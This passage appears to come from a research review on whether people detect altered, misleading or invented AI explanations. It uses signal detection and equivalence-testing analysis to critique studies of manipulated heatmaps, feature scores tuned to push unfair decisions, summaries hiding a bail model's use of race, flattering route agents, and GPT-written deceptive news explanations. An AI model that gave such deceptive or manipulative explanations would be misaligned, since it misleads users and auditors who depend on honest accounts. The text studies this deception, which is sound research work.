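The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a proportion of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 when the person can't tell the two kinds apart. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the person is reluctant to call anything altered.

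To apply this to Rahimi and Jain's survey, one has to count every disagreement as a judgement that the highlighting was altered, which the question did not quite ask. The hit rate is then 2.41/5 = 0.482. Participants accepted 4.02 of the 5 genuine cases, so the false-alarm rate is 0.98/5 = 0.196. The rest is arithmetic:

d′ = −0.045 − (−0.856) ≈ 0.81

c = −½ (−0.045 − 0.856) ≈ 0.45

Rahimi and Jain's participants had some ability to tell the two kinds apart, but they leaned clearly towards acceptance and accepted more than half of the random highlighting. The score of 64% does not show this leaning. A group that objected to 80.4% of the random highlighting and 51.8% of the genuine highlighting would have the same score and the same d′ of 0.81, but its c would be −0.45, reflecting a leaning towards rejection. The hit rate alone would be even more misleading, since a group that objected to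 48% of everything would have the same hit rate with a d′ of 0.

A leaning isn't necessarily a mistake. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) points out that the best criterion depends on the gains and losses attached to each outcome. If correct judgements cost nothing and a proportion *p* of explanations are altered, the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) × ln [ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

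With half the explanations altered, the participants' criterion c of 0.45 would be the best choice if a false alarm were about 1.4 times as bad as a miss. That weighting might suit a reader who wants to get through many reviews, but it is unlikely to suit an auditor.

These figures only illustrate the method, because they come from averages over all 56 people. Pooling can distort d′ when people have different thresholds. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1.5, but one is cautious, with a c of 1, and the other is suspicious, with a c of −1. Their hit rates are 40% and 96%, and their false-alarm rates are 4% and 60%. The averages are 68% and 32%, which give a d′ of only 0.94. Participants' scores on random highlighting ran from 0 to 5, so their willingness to object varied a lot, and 0.81 may underestimate the typical person's sensitivity.

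Calculating d′ for each person first would avoid this problem, but with five reviews of each kind, some participants had rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually adjust such rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI* added 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases, so five hits out of five became 5.5/6, or 0.917. Another common rule replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, which gives 0.9. For someone with a perfect score on all ten reviews, d′ would be 2.77 by the first rule and 2.56 by the second. This difference of about 0.2 comes entirely from the choice of rule, and it would shrink to about 0.04 with 20 reviews of each kind.

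Other measures don't need an adjustment for a perfect score. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies signal detection theory to the explanations of recommender systems and uses one such measure, A′, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. A′ is about 0.74 for Rahimi and Jain's pooled rates.

Signal detection theory also lets researchers compare results from different tasks. Someone with a d′ of 0.81 and no leaning toward either answer would judge about 66% of single explanations correctly, but would pick the altered explanation out of a pair about 72% of the time, because two explanations provide more information than one. So 72% accuracy with pairs does not show better detection than 66% accuracy with single explanations.

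### When altered explanations are rare

Rahimi and Jain altered half of their explanations. Outside experiments, the proportion altered is usually unknown and may be far lower. The lower it is, the less likely it is that an explanation someone objects to was actually altered, even if people's sensitivity and threshold stay the same.

If 5,000 of 10,000 explanations are altered, people with the same hit and false-alarm rates object to 2,410 of them and to 980 of the 5,000 genuine ones, so about 71% of their objections are right. If only 100 are altered, people object to about 48 of them and to about 1,940 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 2.4% of their objections are right, or about one in 41. For half of the objections to be right in the second case, people would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 19.6% to about 0.5% without missing any more alterations.

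Judging by the overall score would lead to the opposite conclusion. With 100 altered explanations, the score rises from 64% to 80% only because most explanations are now genuine and people accept most genuine ones. Someone who accepted every explanation would score 99%.

People may behave differently when alterations are rare, though the example assumes they don't. The evidence comes from experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, and that the effect is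 hard to reduce.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 40 to 60% of cases with one where they appeared in 1 to 30%. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average criterion shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations higher when targets were common, but this difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.37) rules out a large change but not a modest one.

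If a similar shift raised the c in Rahimi and Jain's survey from 0.45 to 1 while d′ stayed at 0.81, people would miss 72% of the altered explanations instead of 52%. Their false-alarm rate would fall to 8%, but if one explanation in a hundred were altered, their objections would hardly be more reliable, with only 3.4% of them right.

It is uncertain whether the shift would occur with explanations. Caruso and colleagues found that it was considerably larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, and readers of explanations seldom get such feedback. In other experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who sorted items into categories without feedback shifted the other way. As one category became rarer, they began to count more borderline items as belonging to it. Deciding whether highlighting looks odd is perhaps closer to sorting than to searching for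 a weapon. If so, readers who rarely see an altered explanation might begin to object to more genuine ones.

### When ratings do not differ

Many researchers don't ask participants whether an explanation was altered, and instead compare ratings of trust or usefulness for altered and unaltered explanations. Similar ratings don't establish that people noticed nothing, although Li and Yin (2024) interpret a lack of significant differences this way in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. People may notice an alteration without changing their rating, for example because the explanation still looks useful. Some may also raise their rating while others lower it, which leaves the average unchanged.

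A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a difference that matters. For example, Schneider and colleagues collected 3,500 answers and found a difference of 0.16 points in the ratings, with p = 0.008, which implies a standard error of about 0.06. With a quarter of the answers, the standard error would have doubled and the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.18. The researchers might then have reported that people could not tell the difference.

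An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a margin, which is the range of differences they would regard as negligible. They then run two tests, one for whether the true difference is above the lower end of the margin and one for whether it is below the upper end. If each uses the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

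Suppose the margin is 0.3 points in either direction. With all 3,500 answers, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.06 to 0.26. It lies within the margin but excludes zero, so the ratings differ, but negligibly. With a quarter of the answers, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.36. It includes zero and extends beyond the margin, so the study can show neither a difference nor equivalence. An ordinary significance test would show only that the difference was not significant.

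The conclusion depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.2 points, the 3,500 answers would not have shown equivalence. Statistics alone can't determine the right margin, so researchers have to justify their choice. They also need enough participants to make the interval narrow enough to fit inside the margin.

An equivalence test on trust ratings can show only that average trust was about the same. To show that people can't detect an alteration, researchers would have to ask them about it directly and apply the test to d′. They might set the margin at 0.2, which corresponds to about 54% correct for someone who doesn't favor either answer. If the whole confidence interval for d′ lay between −0.2 and 0.2, researchers could conclude that people, on average, did little better than guessing.

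## Detection of altered highlights, heatmaps and feature scores

In five experiments with altered highlights, heatmaps or feature scores, the researchers never asked participants whether an explanation had been altered. Participants judged a label, guessed a person's age, predicted an AI's output or made a decision with an AI's help, and some rated the explanations afterwards. The results provide considerable evidence of how altered explanations influence people, but any conclusion about detection is an inference.

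### Highlights for a false label

Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 25 film reviews with a label (positive or negative) and Grad-CAM highlighting, and rated whether the classification was correct. The label was either the model's own or the opposite one, chosen at random, and the highlighting always matched the label shown. The researchers excluded people who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time, which left 140 participants.

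Average agreement with false labels on film reviews was only 0.16 points lower than with true labels, and still on the "agree" side of the scale, although the false labels should have been easy to spot. The model's own mistakes may explain a small part of why the difference was so small. It misclassified 13% of reviews, and reversing a wrong label makes it right. If the reviews were a random sample, the difference between right and wrong labels would be about 0.22 points, which is still small.

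The highlighting may have made the false labels more convincing, but the experiment can't show this, because no group saw the labels without highlighting. No one saw a true label with altered highlighting either, which would have tested whether people can detect an altered explanation. Schneider and colleagues tried omission and noise only on their automated detectors.

### Heatmaps unrelated to the output

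Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did the reverse: they kept the AI's output the same and changed only the heatmap. They recruited 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess the ages of people in photographs, with a bonus for the best guessers. There were about 83 people in each group, and they made about ten guesses each. Most groups saw an AI's prediction before guessing, and three of these also saw a heatmap, with a short guide to reading it and a request to take it into account:

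- The "strong" heatmap came from the model that had made the prediction. It mostly highlighted the area around the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- The "spurious" heatmap came from another model, which had learned from photographs where the brightness of the background gave away the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- The "random" heatmap consisted of blobs near the edge of the photograph, whatever the photograph showed.

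| What people saw | Average error in years (95% confidence interval) | Average rating of the explanations (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) | – |
| Prediction and strong heatmap | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious heatmap | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) | 4.71 |

Seeing the AI's prediction helped, but the heatmaps made no significant difference to accuracy. Someone who copied the AI would have been wrong by 8.5 years on average, and all four groups that saw predictions did about as well. Chu and colleagues also measured reliance, as the distance between a person's guess and the AI's prediction, and again found no significant differences between the heatmaps, even for photographs where the prediction was poor. Being told how accurate the model was might have reassured participants,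 so the researchers withheld this information from two further groups, but the faulty heatmaps still had no significant effect.

These results do not rule out an effect. Chu and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a difference of one year, but the difference in error between the strong and random heatmaps was 0.7 years. For reliance, the confidence interval is compatible with random heatmaps moving guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction, which the researchers acknowledge could be a substantial effect.

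The ratings don't clearly show whether people noticed anything wrong, because a single survey item asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A person could find blobs on a wall easy to understand but unreasonable. Still, the random heatmaps received the lowest average rating, and the written comments show that some people saw a problem. One participant in the spurious group called the explanations "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another, who had seen random heatmaps, wrote that the AI was bad at recognising faces but that they had gone along with its age estimates because they mostly sounded right.

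That second participant noticed the fault and relied on the AI anyway, which was sensible because its predictions were useful. If many others did the same, reliance would look unchanged even though people had noticed the fault. Chu and colleagues did not count how many comments mentioned odd heatmaps, so it is unclear how many participants noticed.

When people have to predict a classifier's output, a useless heatmap might do more harm, because they can't just copy the answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 people. Participants saw images with heatmaps and the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for new images. The paper reports that uninformative heatmaps, included as a control, made people worse at these predictions.

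The results only partly support this. Relative to a score of 1 for people without heatmaps, people with uninformative heatmaps scored 0.95 and 0.94 for accuracy in two of the tasks and 1.02 in a third, which used pictures of leaves. Colin and colleagues report no separate test of the difference between uninformative heatmaps and none. A score just below 1 could mean that the heatmaps misled everyone slightly, or that they misled a few people while most ignored them. Those who ignored the heatmaps may have noticed that they were useless, but prediction scores don't measure whether they did.

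### Heatmaps that are partly misplaced

Colin and colleagues compared several explanation methods and found no clear link between the methods' computed faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the classifier. Baer and colleagues object that heatmaps from different methods also differ in appearance and complexity, so the results can't be attributed to faithfulness alone. In their own experiment, they made all the heatmaps look alike and changed only their position.

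Each artificial curve had 200 points. A stretch of 30 points contained either a peak, which put the curve in class A, or a valley, which put it in class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so people could not easily find the decisive stretch without help. A correct heatmap showed where it was, but people still had to look at the curve there and work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

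Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlighting sideways. A shift of about 4.5 points left 85% of the highlighting on the decisive stretch of the curve, a shift of 9 points left 70%, and a shift of 13.5 points left 55%. Even the largest shift was less than 7% of the curve's length.

The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. The accuracy in the table is for the 20 curves without feedback, where guessing would give 50%. After these curves, participants described the pattern they thought the simulated AI used.

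| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with 70% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 percentage points lower with 55% correct heatmaps (9.0 to 24.0). It also fell by 8.1 percentage points between 85% and 70% correctness. A shift of nine points on a 200-point curve therefore removed about three quarters of people's advantage over guessing. The estimated drop between 100% and 85% correctness was 6.6 percentage points, but the interval ran from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 14.8.

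Baer and colleagues had decided beforehand that a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would matter. They could rule out a drop that large when heatmap correctness fell from 70% to 55%. They see this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors in the heatmap do no more harm. However, people's accuracy at 70% correctness was only 4.4 points above chance, so it could not have fallen by ten more points unless the heatmaps had made people do worse than guessing. The plateau may only reflect how close accuracy already was to chance. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the misplaced ones misled people or just didn't help them.

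Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, while many others performed close to chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the outputs correctly. The misplaced highlighting therefore seems to have harmed mainly the people who would otherwise have learned to use it. People who couldn't use a correct heatmap probably also had little chance of noticing when one was wrong.

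Participants' ratings followed the correctness of the heatmaps, but less closely than their predictions of the AI did. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with fully correct heatmaps, 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although only 2 of the 48 people in the 55% group could name the pattern the AI used. Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, those who predicted well also tended to give higher ratings (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero, so a person's rating was almost no help in judging whether they could predict the AI.

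Lower ratings might mean that some participants noticed the highlighting was misplaced. But they also learned during the first 20 curves how often their predictions were wrong, and may have rated the explanations lower for that reason. The experiment tested how misplaced heatmaps affect understanding. Nobody asked participants whether the highlighting was in the right place, so we can again only infer whether they detected the problem.

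### Feature scores adjusted to steer decisions

Random or shifted highlighting has no particular aim. Li and Yin adjusted feature scores to steer people towards chosen decisions, while leaving the AI's recommendations as they were. They tried this with harmful and with helpful aims, and compared the adjusted scores with ordinary SHAP and LIME scores in four tasks. Two tasks used short profiles of people, and the other two used short texts. The last four columns give the number of participants in each group:

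| Task | Accuracy of the AI | SHAP | LIME | Adjusted to mislead | Adjusted to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | 76% | 86 | 65 | 82 | 77 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 89 | 71 | 92 | 84 |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 60 | 59 | 71 | 69 |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 88 | 85 | 65 | 46 |

The 1,189 participants were workers in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online study platform. They practised on five cases without the AI, seeing the right answer after each, and then decided 15 cases with the AI's recommendation and one kind of explanation.

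The misleading scores were meant to make people treat two groups unequally. The groups were men and women in the income task, and Black and white defendants in the reoffending task. Biased texts were grouped by political leaning, and toxic texts by the race of the people they targeted. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates and the difference between their false-negative rates. For example, if participants wrongly predicted that 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, but only 20% of the white ones, the difference in false-positive rates would be 15 percentage points.

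The misleading scores significantly increased the difference in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05), but the increase was only marginally significant in the toxicity task (p < 0.1). In the bias task, they significantly increased the difference in false negatives instead (p < 0.01). Li and Yin tested two measures in each of four tasks, so three of eight comparisons were clearly significant, and they do not mention correcting for multiple tests. The adjusted scores influenced people, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests.

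People made significantly more accurate decisions with the altered, helpful scores than with SHAP or LIME scores in the income, reoffending and bias tasks. Accuracy did not improve significantly in the toxicity task, where people with SHAP or LIME scores were already right more than 80% of the time. The helpful scores are a real example of an explanation that helps people without showing how the model works, which Jacovi and Goldberg had illustrated with an imagined heatmap that highlights punctuation.

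### Did people fail to notice the adjusted scores?

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal in the adjusted explanations. They base this on six ratings that participants gave at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5: how well the explanations matched their own understanding of the problem, how useful the explanations were, how easy they were to understand, how well they revealed the AI's decision process, how satisfied participants were with them, and whether participants would trust the AI because of them. In most tasks, the ratings did not differ significantly between adjusted and ordinary scores.

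None of these questions was about whether anything was wrong. Different participants saw the adjusted and ordinary scores, so no one could compare the two. Someone who has only seen adjusted scores may well assume that all such scores look a little odd.

The toxicity task was an exception. People trusted the AI significantly more with LIME scores than with the misleading scores (p < 0.01), and felt that the LIME scores matched their own reasoning somewhat better (p < 0.1). Li and Yin mention this in an appendix, but in the main text they write only that people miss the abnormalities "across most tasks". The difference in trust does not prove that people detected the misleading scores, and with so many comparisons it could be due to chance. Still, lower trust should count as evidence that some people noticed something wrong if equal trust counts as evidence that nobody did.

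The groups were also too small for a non-significant result to be strong evidence that the ratings were similar, and Li and Yin did not run an equivalence test. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, comparing the 82 people who saw misleading scores in the income task with the 86 who saw SHAP scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. The chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 points, the size Schneider and colleagues found with 3,500 answers, would be less than 20%.

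The ratings may not have been sensitive enough either. LIME and SHAP can give very different scores for the same case. In the reoffending task, the sum of the SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the AI's prediction, compared with 0.40 for LIME, so people shown LIME scores must often have seen scores that did not add up to the AI's recommendation. Yet Li and Yin report no significant difference in ratings between these two groups. If the ratings did not distinguish LIME from SHAP, it is unsurprising that they did not distinguish either from the adjusted scores. The misleading scores had a correlation of 0.38 in that task, so by this measure they matched the AI's prediction about as well as LIME's did.

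Another difficulty is that Li and Yin adjusted for each participant's trust in AI models when they compared ratings of usefulness and transparency. Their initial survey covered demographics and knowledge of AI, and the only trust question they list is from the final survey. If they used that answer, and the altered feature scores had lowered people's trust, the adjustment would have removed part of the difference they were looking for.

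Even in a proper test, participants might rarely have detected the manipulation, because they never saw the reference explanation and could not change a case to see how the AI responded.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that people made different decisions with adjusted scores while mostly giving those scores ordinary ratings. A company that relied on user satisfaction to check its explanations would probably have had no warning that they were pushing people towards unfair decisions.

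### Size of the alteration, influence and noticing

In these experiments, the size of an alteration did not reliably indicate how much it would influence people. Chu and colleagues showed people random heatmaps unrelated to the model or the face, but people's guesses hardly changed, since they could rely on the model's prediction. When Baer and colleagues moved a highlight by a few per cent of a curve's length, people lost most of their ability to predict what the AI would do, because only the highlight showed them which part of the curve was decisive. An alteration seems to matter most when people need the explanation for the task and have no other way to get the information.

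The effect of an alteration also depends on its direction. Li and Yin's helpful and misleading scores both differed from what an explanation method would have produced, but the helpful scores made decisions more accurate and the misleading ones made them less fair. A measure of only how far the scores have moved, such as the closeness formula, would not distinguish the two.

Whether an explanation influences people is also a poor guide to whether they noticed that it was altered. Some of Chu and colleagues' participants saw that the heatmaps were wrong and still followed the AI, while Li and Yin's participants changed their decisions without giving clearly lower ratings. People do seem to notice large alterations to some extent, since ratings were lowest for the random heatmaps in one experiment and for the most misplaced ones in another. But these differences were modest, and each participant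 saw only one kind of explanation.

Rahimi and Jain's small survey comes closer to testing detection than these larger experiments, because the same people judged both genuine and random highlighting. None of the five experiments provides a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for altered explanations, so they can't show how large an alteration must be for people to notice it.

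## Detection of misleading rules and written reasons

Rules and written reasons describe in words how the model reached its output, whereas highlights and scores leave people to work this out. Readers can compare the description with what they know about the subject, which should make false explanations easier to catch. However, most researchers who have studied them measured trust, decisions or learning, and didn't ask participants whether an explanation was false.

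### A bail model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students to test whether a summary could make a discriminatory model look acceptable. They call the students domain experts, although only 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 claimed some familiarity. The students first marked which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The features came from a dataset of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. The features that most students wanted to exclude were race and gender, and those that most wanted to include were previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

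Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that contradicted the students' preferences by using race and gender and ignoring the two features they wanted. The model consisted of simple rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some participants. One rule classified African American men as risky if they did not pay rent. The researchers also generated three summaries of the model with similar fidelity that mentioned different features.

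In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the summaries, along with its fidelity. They had no time limit to answer whether, based on this explanation, they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
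| Summary | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model if they saw the last of these summaries instead of the model's own rules. They don't give group sizes, but the percentages suggest about ten people in each group. For example, 8 out of 9 compared with 1 out of 11 would give a ratio of 9.8. One more "yes" among the 11 would have halved that ratio, so its exact value means little, but the difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001 with these group sizes). The difference between 70% and 88% may come down to one or two people, so it is weak evidence that including the features students wanted increased their trust.

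The students also explained their answers, and their reasons depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

The students evidently read the rules and knew what to look for, since nearly all of them refused to deploy the model when race and gender were visible, even if the summary also included the features they wanted. Those who trusted the model after seeing the misleading summary presumably made the same check and found nothing, because the summary gave no sign of the hidden features. Comparing the summary with the model's outputs for ordinary defendants would rarely have helped, since the two disagreed in only 1.8% of cases. As in the example of the rule with perfect fidelity, the students needed to see what the model did with two defendants who differed only in race or gender.

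The six remaining students could use an interactive tool to explore the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result fits the idea that students lacked information rather than care.

Lakkaraju and Bastani warned all participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. A very careful reader might have concluded that a model could use race even if its summary didn't mention it. But that is a reason to doubt every such summary, so it wouldn't help the reader tell misleading summaries from honest ones.

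### Three ways to be misled by a reason

The law students failed to notice that the rules in the summary were not the model's rules. People can also miss a false fact or a bad inference, and researchers often don't separate these failures. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a house as Georgian and gives a reason:

- If the reason is "because it has a domed roof" and the roof is flat, a reader who accepts it has missed a false fact. Looking at the photograph is enough to catch the mistake.
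- If the reason is "because it has a front door", the fact is true but does not support the label. A reader who accepts it has missed a bad inference, which takes some knowledge of what distinguishes Georgian houses from others.
- If the reason is "because the front is symmetrical", the fact is true and supports the label. But the model may have recognised a street sign in the corner of the photograph and ignored the house. A reader who believes the explanation has missed that the stated reason was not the model's reason.

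An architect could catch every false fact and bad inference about houses without realizing that the model relied on the sign. To find out, someone would have to cover the sign and see whether the label changed. A reader who catches a false fact may have found a mistake by the model rather than a false explanation, as when an AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

### Reasons that add nothing

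Placebo or "placebic" explanations have the form of a reason but contain no useful information. The idea is older than explainable AI. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tried placebo explanations with an intelligent system and found that they could affect trust about as much as real ones, according to *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). This was an early sign that higher trust doesn't show that people have learned anything from an explanation.

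Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether nearly empty reasons could also change what people do. They showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to choose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, which was typically longer, and participants chose again. Masters and colleagues based the agents' explanations on findings about what people like in an explanation:

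- The exhaustive agent gave a long, truthful text about matters such as directness and traffic signals, without adding anything useful.
- The contrastive agent compared its route only with slower ones and left out the better alternatives.
- The statistical agent gave general formulas for travel time.
- The sociable agent flattered participants about their taste in routes.

Of the 50 participants, 44 (88%) changed their route at least once. The exhaustive and contrastive agents each succeeded more than 43% of the time, while the other two succeeded 15% and 18% of the time. At the end, participants could choose an agent for their own car, and most chose one of the two that had been best at changing their minds. The exhaustive agent was chosen by 40%, the contrastive one by 38%, and one of the other two by 10%, while 12% wanted none.

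The exhaustive agent's text was entirely truthful, so its success can't be due to participants missing a false fact. The contrastive agent's comparisons were misleading because of what they omitted. In both cases, the reason given didn't support the recommendation, and participants could have seen this by checking the travel times on the map. But they may have assumed that the AI had traffic information the map didn't show, which would be a sensible reason to follow it. Masters and colleagues recorded whether participants changed route, but not whether they noticed that the explanations were empty.

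They also tested an agent that recommended a worse route without an explicit explanation, and it changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. However, this agent showed the routes in a table ranked by speed, which made it easier to see that the recommendation was poor. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the persuasion came from the explanations.

### False explanations of news headlines

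Danry and colleagues report on 589 people in the United States who judged news headlines, apparently as part of the experiment with 1,192 participants mentioned earlier. In that experiment, some people saw only an AI's verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true") and could revise each rating after the verdict.

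False verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding a false explanation to the verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points (p = 0.0001).

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after seeing the deceptive ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and people's first ratings may explain some of the difference. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but can move down three after a deceptive one. This measure will also make an honest explanation look unpersuasive if it confirms what people already believe.

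#### Logical validity

Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation was true, the verdict had to be true. For an invented headline saying that a city has banned bicycles, "This is false because the city has never banned any vehicle" would be a valid explanation. "This is false because many residents cycle to work" would be invalid, since the residents might be ignoring the ban.

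If people notice bad inferences, invalid explanations should persuade them less. Danry and colleagues found this effect for false headlines, where belief was 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than with valid ones (p = 0.02). They found no significant effect for true headlines (−0.31 points, p = 0.13). They conclude that people are more likely to reject a deceptive explanation of a false headline if it is illogical, and they suggest teaching logical reasoning as a defence.

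The two estimates are almost the same size, so the study doesn't show that validity matters more for false headlines than for true ones. Their direction is also puzzling. If both estimates measure the same thing, invalid deceptive explanations went with lower belief in both false and true headlines. One would expect readers who had spotted the bad logic to be less persuaded, and so to believe less in false headlines presented as true but more in true headlines presented as false.

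The choice of headlines might explain this. There were only 28, each with a single deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. The analysis also treated all ratings as independent, although each person gave many ratings and the same headlines appeared repeatedly, so the p-value of 0.02 probably overstates the evidence. A better test would show some participants a valid explanation and others an invalid one for the same headline.

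#### Reasoning skill and knowledge

Participants also answered three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist a tempting first answer. Danry and colleagues found no significant link between participants' scores and how strongly deceptive verdicts affected them, with or without explanations. Three questions measure reasoning skill only roughly, so it could still help a little.

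People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation came with them (0.18 points, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that these people may have been overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so believing an explanation full of apparent facts could instead have made them feel better informed.

### Wrong explanations for correct advice

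In the headline experiment, a false explanation always supported a false verdict. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied correct advice paired with a wrong explanation. Its 160 participants, 40 in each of four groups, classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six photographs on their own, then twelve with or without help from an AI, then another six on their own.

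The AI's advice was always correct. The language model GPT-4o wrote the wrong explanations, which described features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to one of the other styles. Participants could not spot the bad inference by checking whether the building had these features, so they had to compare the explanation with a description of the styles, which they could open at any time during the main task.

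Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Help during the main task | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards | Score for the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
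| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the main task, participants given wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than those given correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly less accurate than those given advice alone. Spitzer and colleagues take the difference as evidence that wrong explanations harm human-AI collaboration. It could also have arisen because some participants noticed that an explanation didn't fit the style and doubted the advice too. Since the advice was always right, rejecting it produced a wrong answer. Lower accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether participants were confused by the explanations or recognized that they were wrong.

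Spitzer and colleagues' results don't support their further conclusion that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later without the AI. People who had seen wrong explanations were afterwards 9.2 percentage points less accurate than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085), and they were only about two points less accurate than those who had received advice alone. They still improved by 11.2 points from their first test, while the other two groups with AI advice improved by about 14 points and the group without AI did 2.9 points worse.

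The written descriptions provide slightly better evidence that people learned something wrong. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower on them than those who had received advice alone (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the group with correct explanations (p = 0.104) or the group without AI (p = 0.241). A low score can also mean that a description was vague or incomplete. To show that people picked up false beliefs from the AI, the researchers would need to count how often participants linked a style to the same wrong features that the explanations had mentioned.

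### Invented reasons for an AI's predictions

Participants in the headline and architecture experiments could have objected to an explanation because of what it said about the news or the building. Spillner and colleagues were more interested in whether people would notice "bogus explanations", their term for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI's prediction.

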